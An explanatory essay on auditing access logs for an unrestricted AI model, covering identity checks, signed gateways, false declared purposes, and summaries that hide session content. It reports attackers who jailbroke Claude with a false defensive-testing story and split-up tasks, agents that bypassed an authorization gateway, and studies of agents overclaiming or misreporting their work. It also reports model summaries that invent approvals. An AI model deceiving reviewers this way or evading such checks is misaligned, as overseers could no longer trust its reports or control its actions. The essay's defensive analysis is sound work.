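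A log can also record which agent acted but not which person directed it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes responsibility as a chain that runs from user to agent to skill (an add-on the agent can load) to tool to service. In its example, agent A hands a task to agent B, which uses somebody else's skill to call an outside service and receives sensitive data. The log records B's call, but not that A began the task or that B's skill was chosen during it. The paper also proves, much as Zhao does, that if the relevant records all lack a field a policy depends on, nobody can tell from the log whether anyone broke that policy. So a developer whose rule is "only cleared staff may direct the unrestricted model" has to record who directs the model from the first day, because it can't recover that field from entries that never had it.

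One remedy is a token that names both the person and the agent. A token is a short statement, usually signed, that a program presents to show what it may do. RFC 8693, a 2020 internet standard for exchanging one token for another, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, the agent gets a token that names only Rivera, and the services that receive it cannot tell the agent from Rivera. Under delegation, the token names Rivera as its subject and the agent in a separate actor field. If the agent passes the work on, the new agent becomes the current actor and the earlier one moves to a field nested inside the actor field. The entry could then read "agent eval-7, for A. Rivera", which covers both identities in the audit fields that Munoz cites.

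A delegation token that names Rivera and an agent proves only that the token server paired the two names. Rivera may have authorised the agent for something quite different, and an executive who controls the token server can make it issue any token. Delegation also doesn't help if the executive sits at Rivera's keyboard and uses no agent, because the token then names Rivera alone, just as it would for her own work.

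### Signing each request, and checking it elsewhere

Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, combines a signature on every message with a gateway that decides whether an agent may act. The gateway runs on a separate machine to which the agent has no credentials, so the authorization is "off-host". Each user message arrives with a tag:

tag = HMAC(user's secret key; user ID, session ID, hash of the message, nonce, time)

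HMAC is a hash that mixes in a secret key, so only someone with the key can compute the right value. The nonce is a random number used only once. The gateway checks that the message's timestamp is within 300 seconds of its own clock, that the tag is correct, and that it has not seen the nonce before. The last check stops an attacker from reusing a captured message. The gateway also ties the session to the user who sent its first verified message and rejects messages from anyone else. To use a tool, the agent must cite the latest verified message, and the gateway applies the rules for that message's sender.

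Suppose Rivera's signing key is stored in her badge, and she has to touch the badge to sign each request. An executive who takes over her open session can't forge an entry without the badge, because the gateway won't accept a request that her key hasn't signed. If the key is a file on her laptop, the executive gets it along with the session. Even with a badge, an administrator who controls the laptop could show Rivera one question and have her sign another, because the badge signs whatever the laptop sends it. A signature also doesn't prove that the model ran the signed text and nothing else. Proving that would require attested capture of requests in the serving system.

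HMAC also lets whoever runs the gateway forge a valid message from Rivera at any time. To check a tag, the gateway needs the same secret key that made it, and Kodathala's design keeps the users' keys on the gateway's side, encrypted under a master key that the gateway also holds. If the developer runs the gateway, the tags should not convince the auditor, though they may convince the developer. With public-key signatures, Rivera's device would keep the private key and the gateway would hold only the public one, which can check signatures but not make them.

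Kodathala tested 15 language models on eight attacks, built from published incidents in which agents had obeyed people without authority or leaked data. Refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100% among the models with full results. With the gateway in place, no attack succeeded. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a fixed rule blocks a forbidden call every time, and Kodathala chose both the rules and the scenarios. The comparison of designs on nine case studies from the same incidents is more useful. The gateway stopped all nine, a policy that examined only the contents of calls stopped four, and a design based on delegation tokens stopped none. Kodathala made the versions of the rival designs used in the comparison, so the exact counts deserve some caution.

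The tests did not cover anyone in the executive's position. Kodathala excludes authorised users who misuse permitted access, and concedes that a fully compromised gateway defeats the design. The executive may be able to misuse permitted access or fully compromise the gateway. Agents can also bypass the gateway. In trials with two agent programs whose built-in tools stayed switched on, the model used those tools for the sensitive action and never consulted the gateway, so an access log fed by the gateway would have no entry for that action.

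### A second person

The developer could also require a second employee, using a separate key, to approve each request before the unrestricted model starts a session. This applies Clark and Wilson's separation of duties, and it proves that one credential was used to make the request and another to approve it. If the executive controls Rivera's account but not the approver's, the plan can succeed only with an accomplice or a mistake.

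Suppose an approver sees a request from A. Rivera for a safety evaluation under ticket 4471, thinks it looks fine, and approves it. The approval is evidence that Rivera made the request only if the approver also reached her some other way, such as by phoning her or walking to her desk. Otherwise, the approval only confirms that the request looked like one she might make.

Approval schemes can also become lax over time. Fujitsu had a formal process for authorising changes to branch data, but the High Court found that staff gave many of the approvals after the changes had been made. In many cases, the person who requested a change was also supposed to monitor it. The log's cryptography can prevent late approvals if the developer submits each approval as an entry and the model does not start until the auditor has saved a tree head that includes it, though the approver may still not have been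 paying attention.

To address the second failing, the system can reject approvals from the requester's own account, but it can't easily detect that the approver's career depends on the executive. An approver from the outside body could refuse more easily, but outsiders would then see requests the developer may want to keep private.

### Telling the person whose name is in the entry

The outside body could notify Rivera of each entry under her name, with the time, the model and the length of the session, so that she need not read the whole log. It should take these details directly from the log and send them to an address she gave it herself, because the executive can divert the notices if the developer sends them or keeps the address list. An inclusion proof with each notice would let Rivera show later what the log held about her. A verifiable map from each name to its list of entries would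 let her check that she had been notified of them all, provided the auditor also checks the map against the log.

In Louisville, such notices would have told the detective about 150 immigration searches while they were going on. He might still not have objected, because he would have had to admit sharing his password, for which the department later disciplined him. A developer that wants its staff to report misuse of their names will have to be lenient with people who lent a login for a harmless reason and speak up promptly.

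In Horizon's case, by contrast, Godeseth testified that the Post Office had specifically decided against a button for disputing an entry. A subpostmaster who disagreed had to telephone a helpline, and Horizon did not record the dispute. Subpostmasters could see their detailed transaction logs for only 42 days, later 60. A notice therefore needs to give the recipient a way to reply, and the log should include the reply. Rivera should be able to submit a signed denial directly to the log operator, who would append it like any other entry.

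Rivera's denial doesn't settle whether the entry is wrong, because a researcher who had misused the model would deny it too. The auditor has to weigh the denial against the credentials used. If a password opened the session, the denial is quite believable. If her badge signed every request, she has lost control of the badge or her laptop, or she is lying, and an investigator can look into each possibility. Silence is weaker evidence than a denial, because she might be on leave or might have stopped reading after the fortieth notice that week. Giving agents separate names helps, because a daily digest can then cover the hundreds of sessions they open and leave her own few sessions easy to check.

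### When Rivera has agreed to it

These safeguards are much weaker if Rivera is helping the executive. She can hand over her badge, or sit at the desk and touch it for each request the executive dictates. Her signatures will be valid, a delegation token will correctly name her and her agent, and she will delete the notices. A fingerprint reader on the badge would only prove that she touched it.

In a 2026 police case, an officer in Savannah, Georgia, gave her Flock login to her husband, an ICE agent, although her department does not share its Flock data with ICE. IBTimes UK's *ICE Agent Ran 983 Secret License Plate Searches on Mostly Hispanic Drivers* describes the case, drawing on records obtained by the television station WJCL. The searches ran from January to July and covered 97 number plates. An internal audit caught them because roughly 140 searches a month was unusually high for her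 account. A volume check would not catch the executive in the invented case, who needed only one session.

Two of the remedies still give some protection. A gateway that limits what any researcher may do also limits an executive who borrows a researcher's identity, as long as the executive can't change its rules. If an independent approver is required, the plan also needs either a third participant or an approver careless enough to be fooled.

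An entry that names the wrong person can also still help investigators find the right one. The log in Savannah recorded the officer's account, not her husband's name. IBTimes UK's *Savannah Police Officer Fired for Giving Flock Login to ICE Agent Husband* reports that she told investigators he had made most of the searches, and that he then acknowledged asking for her credentials.

A developer can build on this by narrowing the claim in the principal field. Instead of "A. Rivera used the model", the entry could read "a session opened with the key registered to A. Rivera, who answers for its use". An auditor can check that against the list of keys, and it stays true if she lends the badge. Rivera could no longer excuse herself by showing that somebody else did the typing. The threat of an audit works less well on her than it might on the Savannah officer, because a senior executive is asking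 for her badge, and she may be more afraid of refusing than of an audit.

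## Entries that give a false purpose

An entry can name the right person and still give a false reason for the session. If the executive in the invented case had logged in under their own name and typed "safety evaluation", the entry would have passed every identity check. The declared purpose, unlike the name, model or time, describes what the person intends to do. Two researchers might ask the unrestricted model the same twenty questions about how a governor could delay an election, one to count refusals and the other to get the answers. Their transcripts could be identical, and the difference would be in what each researcher does afterwards.

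Most software avoids this difficulty by treating a purpose as a label. According to *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015), one of the most serious problems in the field is that purposes lack a defined meaning and systems usually handle them as "atomic identifiers". A program can check that "safety evaluation" is on the list of allowed reasons and that Rivera may give it, but nothing connects the label to what she then does.

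### A purpose is part of a plan

*Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) formally defines an action as being for a purpose if the person chose it as part of a plan to achieve that purpose. The action is still for that purpose if the plan fails, but an action that only happens to serve a purpose is not for it.

A survey tested this against ordinary usage by asking about a hospital that may share patients' records with a specialist only for treatment. Of the 187 people whose answers counted, 95% thought a case worker had obeyed the rule if the worker planned to treat the patient but the specialist's treatment failed. If the worker planned only to save money and the treatment worked, 71% thought the worker had broken the rule. People were told what the worker was planning, which an auditor never learns, and this may have nudged them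 towards thinking about plans.

Their main example is a doctor who works at a hospital and also owns a private practice that analyses X-rays with a new technique. He is allowed to send a patient's record to the practice only for treatment, but an auditor suspects he does it for the money. To check, the auditor models the hospital as a Markov decision process, a standard description of planning under uncertainty. The model consists of the states a case can be in, the actions open to the doctor in each state, the probability of each result, and a reward for how well an action serves one chosen purpose. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ, which is below 1.

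For the purpose of treatment, a diagnosis earns 12 and everything else earns 0. When the doctor takes an X-ray, there is a 90% chance that it shows the problem and he can make the diagnosis himself. Otherwise he has to send the record to his practice, whose test leads to a diagnosis 80% of the time. With γ set at 0.9 for illustration, the values are:

- Clear X-ray: diagnosing at once is worth 12. Sending the record first and then diagnosing is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8.
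- Unclear X-ray: sending the record is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64. Stopping is worth 0.

A doctor who cares only about treatment sends the record when the X-ray is unclear and keeps it when the X-ray is clear. A doctor who cares only about profit sends it every time, because for the purpose of profit the model gives 9 for each record sent and nothing for a diagnosis.

| What the log shows | Fits treatment? | Fits profit? | What the auditor can conclude |
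|---|---|---|---|
| Clear X-ray, record sent | No | Yes | He did not send it for treatment, so he broke the rule |
| Unclear X-ray, record sent | Yes | Yes | Nothing. He has "tenable deniability" |
| Clear X-ray, record not sent | Yes | No | He was not acting for profit |

The auditor compares the behaviours that could have produced the log with those an ideal planner might show when pursuing the permitted purpose. If the two sets have nothing in common, the person broke the rule. If they overlap, the audit is inconclusive, because some other purpose could have led to the same actions. On this account, it is practically impossible to prove compliance with a rule of the form "only for treatment". *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011), an earlier technical report by the same authors, states that an auditor "can never be sure of the purposes behind an action".

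If the rule instead has the form "not for profit", the auditor can sometimes prove that the doctor obeyed it, as in the last row of the table, but can't prove from his actions that he broke it. An AI developer could adopt rules of both forms, for instance "only for assigned safety work" and "not for gaining political power". Tschantz and colleagues suggest that, when such rules coexist, auditors give priority to cases that fit a forbidden purpose and no permitted one, since in any other case the person can point to an innocent explanation.

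They are not very concerned about the cases this leaves out. A person whose actions all fit the permitted purpose is, at worst, "still doing the right things even if for the wrong reasons". That is fair for the doctor, whose patient gets the right test whatever his motive, but it is much less reassuring for an AI model. An honest evaluator might ask for a plan to take over an election authority, note that the model produced one, and file it, while a dishonest evaluator could make the same request and use the plan. The harm would happen after the session, and the developer's log doesn't cover it.

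The method also assumes that people plan perfectly and pursue one purpose at a time, and that the auditor's model of their situation is right. Audit time grows quickly with the size of that model. On an ordinary laptop of the time, one audit took up to 27 seconds for a model with 1,088 states and up to 70 minutes for one with 16,250. A conversation with a language model has far too many possible states to list, so an auditor of AI sessions could apply the idea only by judgement.

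The method can also be used in advance, to turn a vague purpose into a rule that staff can follow. In the paper's example, a doctor with access to a regional store of medical records can either read a patient's record or study general medical literature. If the chance of seeing a given patient is 1 in 10,000, reading that patient's record serves treatment only if it improves care about 9,700 times as much as studying would. A compliance officer could then forbid doctors to read the record of anyone they have no particular reason to expect. Other people can check whether a doctor had such a reason, just as they can check whether Rivera had an assignment.

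### What people write in reason fields

Several large systems already ask people to state why they are looking at something. Google Cloud gives customers a log of what Google staff do with their data. The sample entry in *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs* includes the employee's job title and location, and a reason made up of the code CUSTOMER_INITIATED_SUPPORT and a case number. Google requires a valid business justification for any access by support or engineering staff, according to *Access Transparency and Access Approval*, and customers can approve or dismiss requests.

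The support code is a good design because a customer who never opened the case can tell that something is wrong. Customers can't check GOOGLE_INITIATED_SERVICE in this way, because it covers work that Google starts itself. The same code appears in a related service that attaches a reason to each request to use a customer's encryption keys. Customers can refuse these requests by code, but Google Cloud's *View justifications* warns that refusing this one makes the service less reliable and hampers recovery from outages, so in practice they have to take Google's word for the reason.

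Another code in the key service does not depend on anyone's stated motive. CUSTOMER_INITIATED_ACCESS means that the customer's own account made the request. Google Cloud's *Justification reason codes* lists a separate version, MODIFIED_CUSTOMER_INITIATED_ACCESS, for when certain other conditions also hold, one of which is that a Google administrator has reset the customer's root-access account. An AI developer could do something similar. If an administrator had recently changed Rivera's credentials, the system could note the change on her next sessions, whatever purpose the user typed.

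Hospitals rely more heavily on typed or selected reasons. Many record systems let staff override the access rules in an emergency, which is known as "break the glass". *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the logs of a hospital where staff used the override so often that Røstad and Edsberg no longer considered it an exception. The log was huge, and many of the reasons were predefined or uninformative, so auditing it for misuse was infeasible. A Norwegian study cited in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* found that staff had authorised themselves to open about half of 100,000 patient records, and that about 45% of the system's users had done so.

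People treat other mandatory explanations much the same way. In two Saudi hospitals, staff who overrode a software warning about a prescription could choose a reason from a menu or type one. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that they gave no reason for 37.7% of overrides and chose "physician approved override" for another 43.3%. Of the 13,461 entries they typed, 68% were nonsense, such as a single letter or "CCCC".

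The largest body of evidence comes from Flock, the number-plate search system whose logs exposed the borrowed logins in Louisville and Savannah. Flock prompts officers for a reason, a case number or both. A staff member of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, told the Wisconsin Examiner about an audit of 11.4 million searches over six months. In 22,743 of them the reason was only dots, and in about 14.5%, or some 1.65 million, it was the single word "investigation". The sheriff's office in Waukesha County, Wisconsin, gave "f" as the reason for 806 searches. Local supervisors were supposed to catch such entries. Have I Been Flocked's *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup*, from a site that campaigns against the system, notes that police chiefs had promised city councils "detailed" reasons and regular audits, but that officers still entered reasons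 such as "inv" and "sus".

These counts cover only visibly empty entries and don't show how many of the plausible reasons were lies. Most of the known misuse came to light because officers wrote down what they were doing, apparently without expecting anyone to read it. When a police department shares its cameras nationally, as 75% of Flock's police customers do, its own audit trail permanently keeps the stated purpose of each search that includes those cameras. According to the ACLU of Oregon, a civil-liberties group, reporters searched those trails and found thousands of entries with words like "immigration" and "deportee". EFF found that more than 80 agencies had entered slurs or stereotypes about Romani people, often without mentioning any suspected crime.

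Flock has changed the field twice since reporters began reading it. In June 2025 it introduced a filter to block impermissible reasons, but officers found that it accepted "hehehe", according to the ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat*. Flock then replaced the text box with a menu. This prevents entries such as dots and nonsense, but someone with a bad reason can pick any acceptable answer from the list, and auditors can no longer spot careless officers by what they type. In December 2025 Flock also removed number plates and officers' names from the logs that agencies see of each other's searches, according to a police reply to a records request quoted in Have I Been Flocked's *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data*. This protects officers and active investigations, but it also removes the details an outsider would need to check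 a stated reason.

### Inferring the reason from other records

Instead of relying on the reason a user typed, an auditor can look for a reason in records kept for other purposes. Fabbri and LeFevre tried this in *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) with a week of access logs from the University of Michigan Health System. The logs held about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users to the records of 124,000 patients, with no stated reasons.

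Their method looks for a path through the hospital's database from the patient whose record someone opened to the person who opened it. If Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave, the appointment table connects the two, and the system can give "Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave" as the explanation. A template is a database query that finds every access with the same kind of path. Each path has to end at the person who opened the record, because an appointment with another doctor doesn't explain why Dr Dave looked.

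Four simple templates explained 90% of accesses: the user had an appointment with the patient, had a visit with the patient, had written a document about the patient, or had opened the record before. Most of that 90% comes from the last template, which treats any repeat access as explained by the earlier one. The other three templates explained only about 11% of first accesses. The schedules listed the doctor but not the nurses and technicians who work with the doctor.

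Fabbri and LeFevre filled the gap by grouping staff who tended to open the same records during the first six days of the week. A nurse's access then counted as explained if someone in the nurse's group had an appointment with the patient. With these groups added, the templates explained over 94% of all accesses on the seventh day. They mined further templates automatically from a larger set of tables, including medication orders, laboratory work and radiology, and these templates explained 73% of first looks that day.

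The often-repeated 94% figure would still leave up to 270,000 accesses a week unexplained, far too many to investigate. An explained access may also be improper. The test for false explanations used fake accesses that paired users and patients at random. Since a typical user opens the records of very few patients, a random pair almost never has a connection in the database. A real snoop is more likely to look up a colleague's patient, a neighbour who came in last week, or somebody whose record they have opened before. The templates would explain all of these accesses if the right connection existed. Fifteen years later, *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026) still lists the limited context in logs and the absence of validated metrics among the gaps left by this early research.

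Records of who is responsible for whom can still make it practical to flag improper access. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* describes a monitoring system at a large academic medical center that, in seven months of 2018, flagged 444 employees for opening the records of patients whose care they had no part in.

An AI developer has comparable records, such as project assignments, tickets, experiment databases and calendars. A template might read "the user belongs to the team that a manager assigned to this ticket". If the executive in the invented case had used their own account, no assignment would have connected them to an evaluation of election questions, and the session would have stood out. It doesn't stand out under Rivera's name, because the assignment connects her to the ticket. This kind of audit therefore gives someone who lies about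 their purpose a reason to steal an identity too, which makes identity checks more valuable. It would also work less well than in a hospital, where patients have appointments, because researchers often explore a model without a written task.

### Attackers who misstated their purpose to Claude

Outsiders gave the best-documented false purpose for using a frontier AI model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and people approved the important steps.

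Claude's training should have led it to refuse. The operators got around this by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and telling Claude that it was helping with defensive testing. They also broke the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on their own, and hid the wider plan from Claude. The deception worked long enough for the campaign to begin, but Anthropic eventually noticed the operation because the activity was sustained.

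This is Anthropic's own account, and it concerns customers rather than staff. An insider with an unrestricted model wouldn't need to persuade it of anything, only to write something acceptable in the log. But splitting up the work could still hide a false purpose from an auditor. If every request in that campaign had been logged with the purpose "defensive security testing", an auditor comparing each entry with its request would have found most of them plausible, because penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their own systems, do the same things. The auditor needs to see all the sessions from one piece of work together, so entries should carry an identifier for the project as well as for the session. An insider could defeat this by spreading the work over several projects, though each would need its own cover story.

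### Tickets, approvals and reading the content

A ticket that someone other than the user opened before the session provides a second source for the declared purpose. Norway's health sector has a strict rule of this kind. Under what *Fact sheet 14* calls decision-based access control, staff can open a patient's record only after a decision to give the patient care exists. A developer's system could likewise refuse to start a session unless a manager had assigned the ticket to the user, the ticket was still open, and its scope included the unrestricted model.

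Requiring a case number adds very little if the field accepts any number. Ban the Cams' *Surveillance Supporters Tout Police Audit Logs* (2025) asserts that officers can easily circumvent Flock's case-number requirement, and argues that each exposure of misconduct encourages officers to be more deceptive. These are a campaigner's claims, made without measurements, but they are plausible wherever nobody looks up the number.

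Suppose ticket 4471 is real, and a manager did assign it to Rivera. The executive could find it in the ticket system and cite it, and all the automatic checks would pass. The ticket shows that the task existed, but not that this session was spent on it. The manager is best placed to notice, because they are waiting for results. If the manager has to review the list of sessions that cite a ticket before closing it, the executive's session will either have no results or be one more than Rivera reports. The executive could also run a genuine test to have something to hand in, but would then need Rivera to cooperate or have to pass the results off as hers.

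Requiring sessions to cite a ticket works less well against senior staff. An executive can tell a subordinate to open a ticket called "miscellaneous safety testing" and log a year of sessions under it. The auditor can search the log for tickets with vague scopes, no end date or an unusual number of sessions, without reading any transcripts. Approval by a second person has a similar weakness, because the approver knows the purpose only from what the requester typed.

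The remaining method is a rough one, which is to compare the declared purpose with the content of the session. The reader asks whether somebody with that purpose would have had any reason to do what the transcript shows. Someone testing whether the model will help to subvert an election has an answer once the model has helped. If the user then spends two hours revising the plan to fit a particular budget and include the real names of the officials, the extra work adds nothing to the evaluation. This judgement is much easier when the declared purpose is narrow, such as running a named test set.

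The comparison depends on having the genuine transcript, which the auditor in the invented case lacks. It can also miss false entries and cast doubt on true ones. A careful executive can keep to what a tester might do, ask one question per session, and combine the answers elsewhere. Some honest evaluators hold long conversations that use realistic names, to find out whether a model that refuses at first gives way later. These sessions look suspicious, and there may be many more of them than sessions logged with a false purpose.

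### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose a developer's log gains 50,000 entries a year, 5 of which give a false purpose. A program compares each transcript with its declared purpose and flags 90% of the false entries and, by mistake, 2% of the honest ones. These numbers are invented, but the error rates would be respectable for a task that people find hard.

In a typical year, the reader flags 4 or 5 of the 5 false entries (0.9 × 5 = 4.5) and about 1,000 of the 49,995 honest ones (0.02 × 49,995). About 1 in 223 of these roughly 1,004 flags is right. Investigating them at half an hour each takes some 500 hours, more than twelve weeks of full-time work for one person. That person would probably clear a couple of hundred honest entries before finding the first false one, and by then would have stopped trusting the flags.

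Some improvements help much more than others.

| Version of the check | False entries flagged | Honest entries flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 90% of false and 2% of honest entries | 4.5 | about 1,000 | 1 in 223 |
| Flags all false entries and 2% of honest ones | 5 | about 1,000 | 1 in 201 |
| Flags 90% of false and 0.1% of honest entries | 4.5 | about 50 | 1 in 12 |
| Two independent checks, each with the original rates, must agree | about 4 | about 20 | 1 in 6 |

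Catching every false entry would barely raise the share of flagged entries that are false, because honest entries outnumber false ones by 10,000 to 1. Reducing false alarms would raise it a lot. Requiring two checks to agree would raise it most if the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Two programs reading the same transcript would wrongly flag the same odd but honest evaluations, so the second would remove few of the false alarms. The second check should use different evidence, such as whether the manager who opened the ticket ever received results.

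The 90% detection rate is also optimistic for the case that matters most, an executive who knows how the reader works and can rehearse a session against it. A developer would have to measure the rate on known false entries, which come from people who got caught or from staff pretending to lie for a test. For the executive, the rate might be closer to the 2% at which the reader flags everyone.

An auditor can still get some use out of the first version by making the second step quick. Before anyone opens a transcript, the outside body could ask the ticket's owner whether the work arrived, and ask the person named in the entry to answer the notice about it. This would clear most of the thousand honest entries in a day or two, though it would cause some irritation. But an executive who had used their own account would confirm the session, and the check would then depend on the ticket's owner,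 who may report to the executive.

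## Summaries that hide what was asked and answered

Until an auditor opens the transcript, the summary in the entry is the only account of what the user asked and what the model answered.

### Why logs hold summaries, and who writes them

Developers have good reasons to keep transcripts out of a log. Prompts contain personal details about staff and the people they write about. Outputs can contain dangerous material, so if the log included the plan from the invented case, every reader would have a copy. Transcripts can also reveal how a model works. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave a model's raw reasoning out of their recorder, partly because it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns and because model providers may forbid customers to log it.

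Such concerns can limit even an investigation that a company has invited. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers an attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, by about 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation. OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, but allowed it to publish only thirty verbatim snippets of the agents' reasoning.

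Volume is also a problem. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that an agent may take thousands of actions and produce millions of tokens (the word fragments models read and write). METR's three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They delegated most of the reading to AI agents and used roughly $400,000 worth of model access in six days.

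The user can write the summary, but has the strongest motive to make it misleading. A classifier, a program that sorts sessions into fixed categories, is harder to influence, but a label such as "elections, research" fits both an evaluation and a plot. The model can also write the summary when the session ends, so the developer doesn't have to show the content to anyone else. If an executive using the model can still give it instructions at that point, they can ask for a bland summary, and an unrestricted model will probably comply. A developer that wants model-written summaries should therefore produce them in a separate step that the user can't alter. Even then, the executive could add text to the session to influence the summarising model.

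### Misleading without a false sentence

The summary in the Rivera entry, "Tested refusals on election questions", was false as the case stood, but the executive could easily make it true. Suppose the session had 41 requests, and the executive began with three questions from the developer's standard refusal test. The other 38 requests produced the plan. A fair summary might read:

> The user asked the model three questions from the standard election refusal test, and the model answered them. In the other 38 requests, over about two hours, the user asked for a plan to take control of a particular election authority and had the model revise it to fit the authority's real budget and officials. The model refused none of the requests. The user saved the final plan.

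The executive could submit this one instead:

> Ran questions from the standard election refusal test on the unrestricted model. The model refused none of the 41 requests in the session, which included an extended scenario on the governance of an election authority. Saved the output for follow-up.

The executive could defend every sentence of the summary. The user did run questions from the test, the model refused nothing, and seizing an election authority does concern its governance. The summary hides much of the exchange by putting the three test questions first and giving the 38 others half a sentence. The choice of category hides more, because "scenario" suggests that nobody meant the requests and "governance" covers both civics lessons and coups. Vague wording hides the rest, since "an election authority" could be imaginary and "the output" could be a spreadsheet of refusals.

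An auditor who later obtained the transcript would feel deceived but would struggle to point to a lie. The developer can partly fix this by replacing free text with questions that have checkable answers: how many requests fell within the declared task, how many did not, which real people or organisations the user named, and what the user saved. An entry of "3 within the task, 38 outside it" would expose the executive, while "41 within the task" would be a false claim that the transcript refutes.

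In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much a reader can learn from agents' reports, using 4,799 questions about what happened while agents worked on 37 programming tasks. An AI reader scored 92.7% with the full record, but 52.0% with only the agent's instructions and reports. Two human annotators examined a sample of the missing facts, and each attributed the largest share (55% and 59%) to things the reports mentioned in too little detail. For example, one report mentioned a test with a fake database client but did not identify the two scripts involved or what each was for, and the reader could not work this out.

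Merely mentioning a missing fact did not help readers. When a writer with the full record rewrote the reports at the same length, scores rose by only about eight points. A short summary loses a lot even when its writer is honest and well informed, so an auditor should not treat a thin one as a sign of deceit.

### How accurately models describe their own work

A model that summarises a session is describing its own conduct, which models have often done inaccurately. In April 2025 the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 had described taking actions it never took. OpenAI attributed such false descriptions to training in which graders rewarded attempts that looked successful, and said it had reduced them by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for reporting failure.

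Newer models do something similar. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files and report how they had scoped the review. A file counted as touched if a single line unique to it had reached the model. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. The three GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI released after its work on o3, were misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

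The models misled readers in different ways. When Claude Opus 5 left files unread, it falsely claimed a full review 59% of the time but never simply kept silent about the gap. Grok 4.6 made a false claim only 9.8% of the time but kept silent 65.9% of the time. A check for false statements alone would rate Grok as fairly honest, although it misled readers more often than Claude did. The scenarios were deliberately laborious, and Smyth and colleagues warn against applying these rates to all agent work.

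In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with records of the work, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user objected, 69.3% overstated success. One agent reported that it had repaired a database setup, but its new code was discarding every command.

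Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, used the same public collection of sessions as Yang and colleagues, so the two sets of results are not fully independent. They found that an agent's final report referred to about one in eleven of its actions. Since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims, most of these omissions were unavoidable. They also found that reports followed the record of actions when agents kept to their plans, but the further agents strayed, the more their reports resembled the abandoned plan.

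In an access log, the declared purpose describes what the user plans to do. If the summarising model reads "safety evaluation, ticket 4471" before it reads the session, it may describe whatever follows as an evaluation. Nobody has tested this, but a developer can easily avoid the risk by withholding the purpose until the model has written the summary.

Models can also invent permissions. Agents on long tasks often replace their history with a summary and continue from it. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, tested such summaries on artificial office and coding tasks. Two small open models wrongly described an action as approved in 0.1% and 1.3% of their summaries, and invented a restriction in 1.2% and 2.4%. In one case, a colleague had approved a change and then withdrawn the approval, but the summary treated the approval as still valid. These rates are low, but a false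 "approved by the manager" in an access log could lead an auditor to stop examining the session. Chu also cites OpenAI's figures from training runs, in which OpenAI flagged 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's for instructions to hide failures or invent missing data.

All of this evidence concerns agents that report on their own tasks. A model that describes what a user asked of it has less of its own work to exaggerate, so its error rate could be lower. Developers should measure that rate on their own transcripts before relying on such summaries.

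### Publishing a commitment to the transcript

The main remedy is to keep the short summary in the log and tie it to a full transcript that an auditor can open later. A commitment is a hash published now that lets someone check hidden content later. The procedure has five steps.

1. When the session ends, the developer's system assembles the transcript T and draws a salt r, which is 32 random bytes. It computes c = H(r || T) and puts c in the entry beside the summary.
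2. The system sends T and r, encrypted, to a custodian outside the developer, who returns a signed receipt. The log operator refuses any entry without one.
3. The auditor saves a tree head that covers the entry.
4. The auditor then chooses some entries at random, obtains T and r for each, recomputes H(r || T) and compares the result with c. An inclusion proof shows that c is in the log.
5. The auditor writes a new summary from T and compares it with the logged one.

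T has to contain more than the conversation. Kirgis and colleagues divide the record of an agent's run into the inputs, the execution loop and the outputs. The inputs include instructions from the model's provider and the surrounding software, which the user may never see. If the executive had given the model a hidden instruction and the transcript left it out, an auditor could misread everything that followed.

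The salt stops people from guessing the transcript. Suppose a session consisted of one prompt from a published set of 10,000, and the model replied "No." Without a salt, anyone who could read the log could hash all 10,000 possible transcripts in under a second and see which one matched. With the salt, they would also have to guess r, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. The salt doesn't let the developer substitute a different transcript, because finding another salt and transcript with the same hash would still mean finding a collision. But the custodian has to keep the salt as carefully as the transcript, since without r nobody can check T.

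The custodian matters because a file cannot be recovered from its hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their published commitments don't make the content obtainable, which takes a separate agreement about storage and disclosure. In their design, the operator of the recorder also holds the master key. If a developer did the same, the custodian would hold files that only the developer could open, and the executive might outrank whoever kept the key. The developer could instead deposit the keys with a second outside party. Neither outsider could then read the files alone, and neither would need the developer's permission to cooperate with an audit. The auditor should open a few ordinary files every month, because an encrypted file of random bytes looks the same as a real one until somebody decrypts it.

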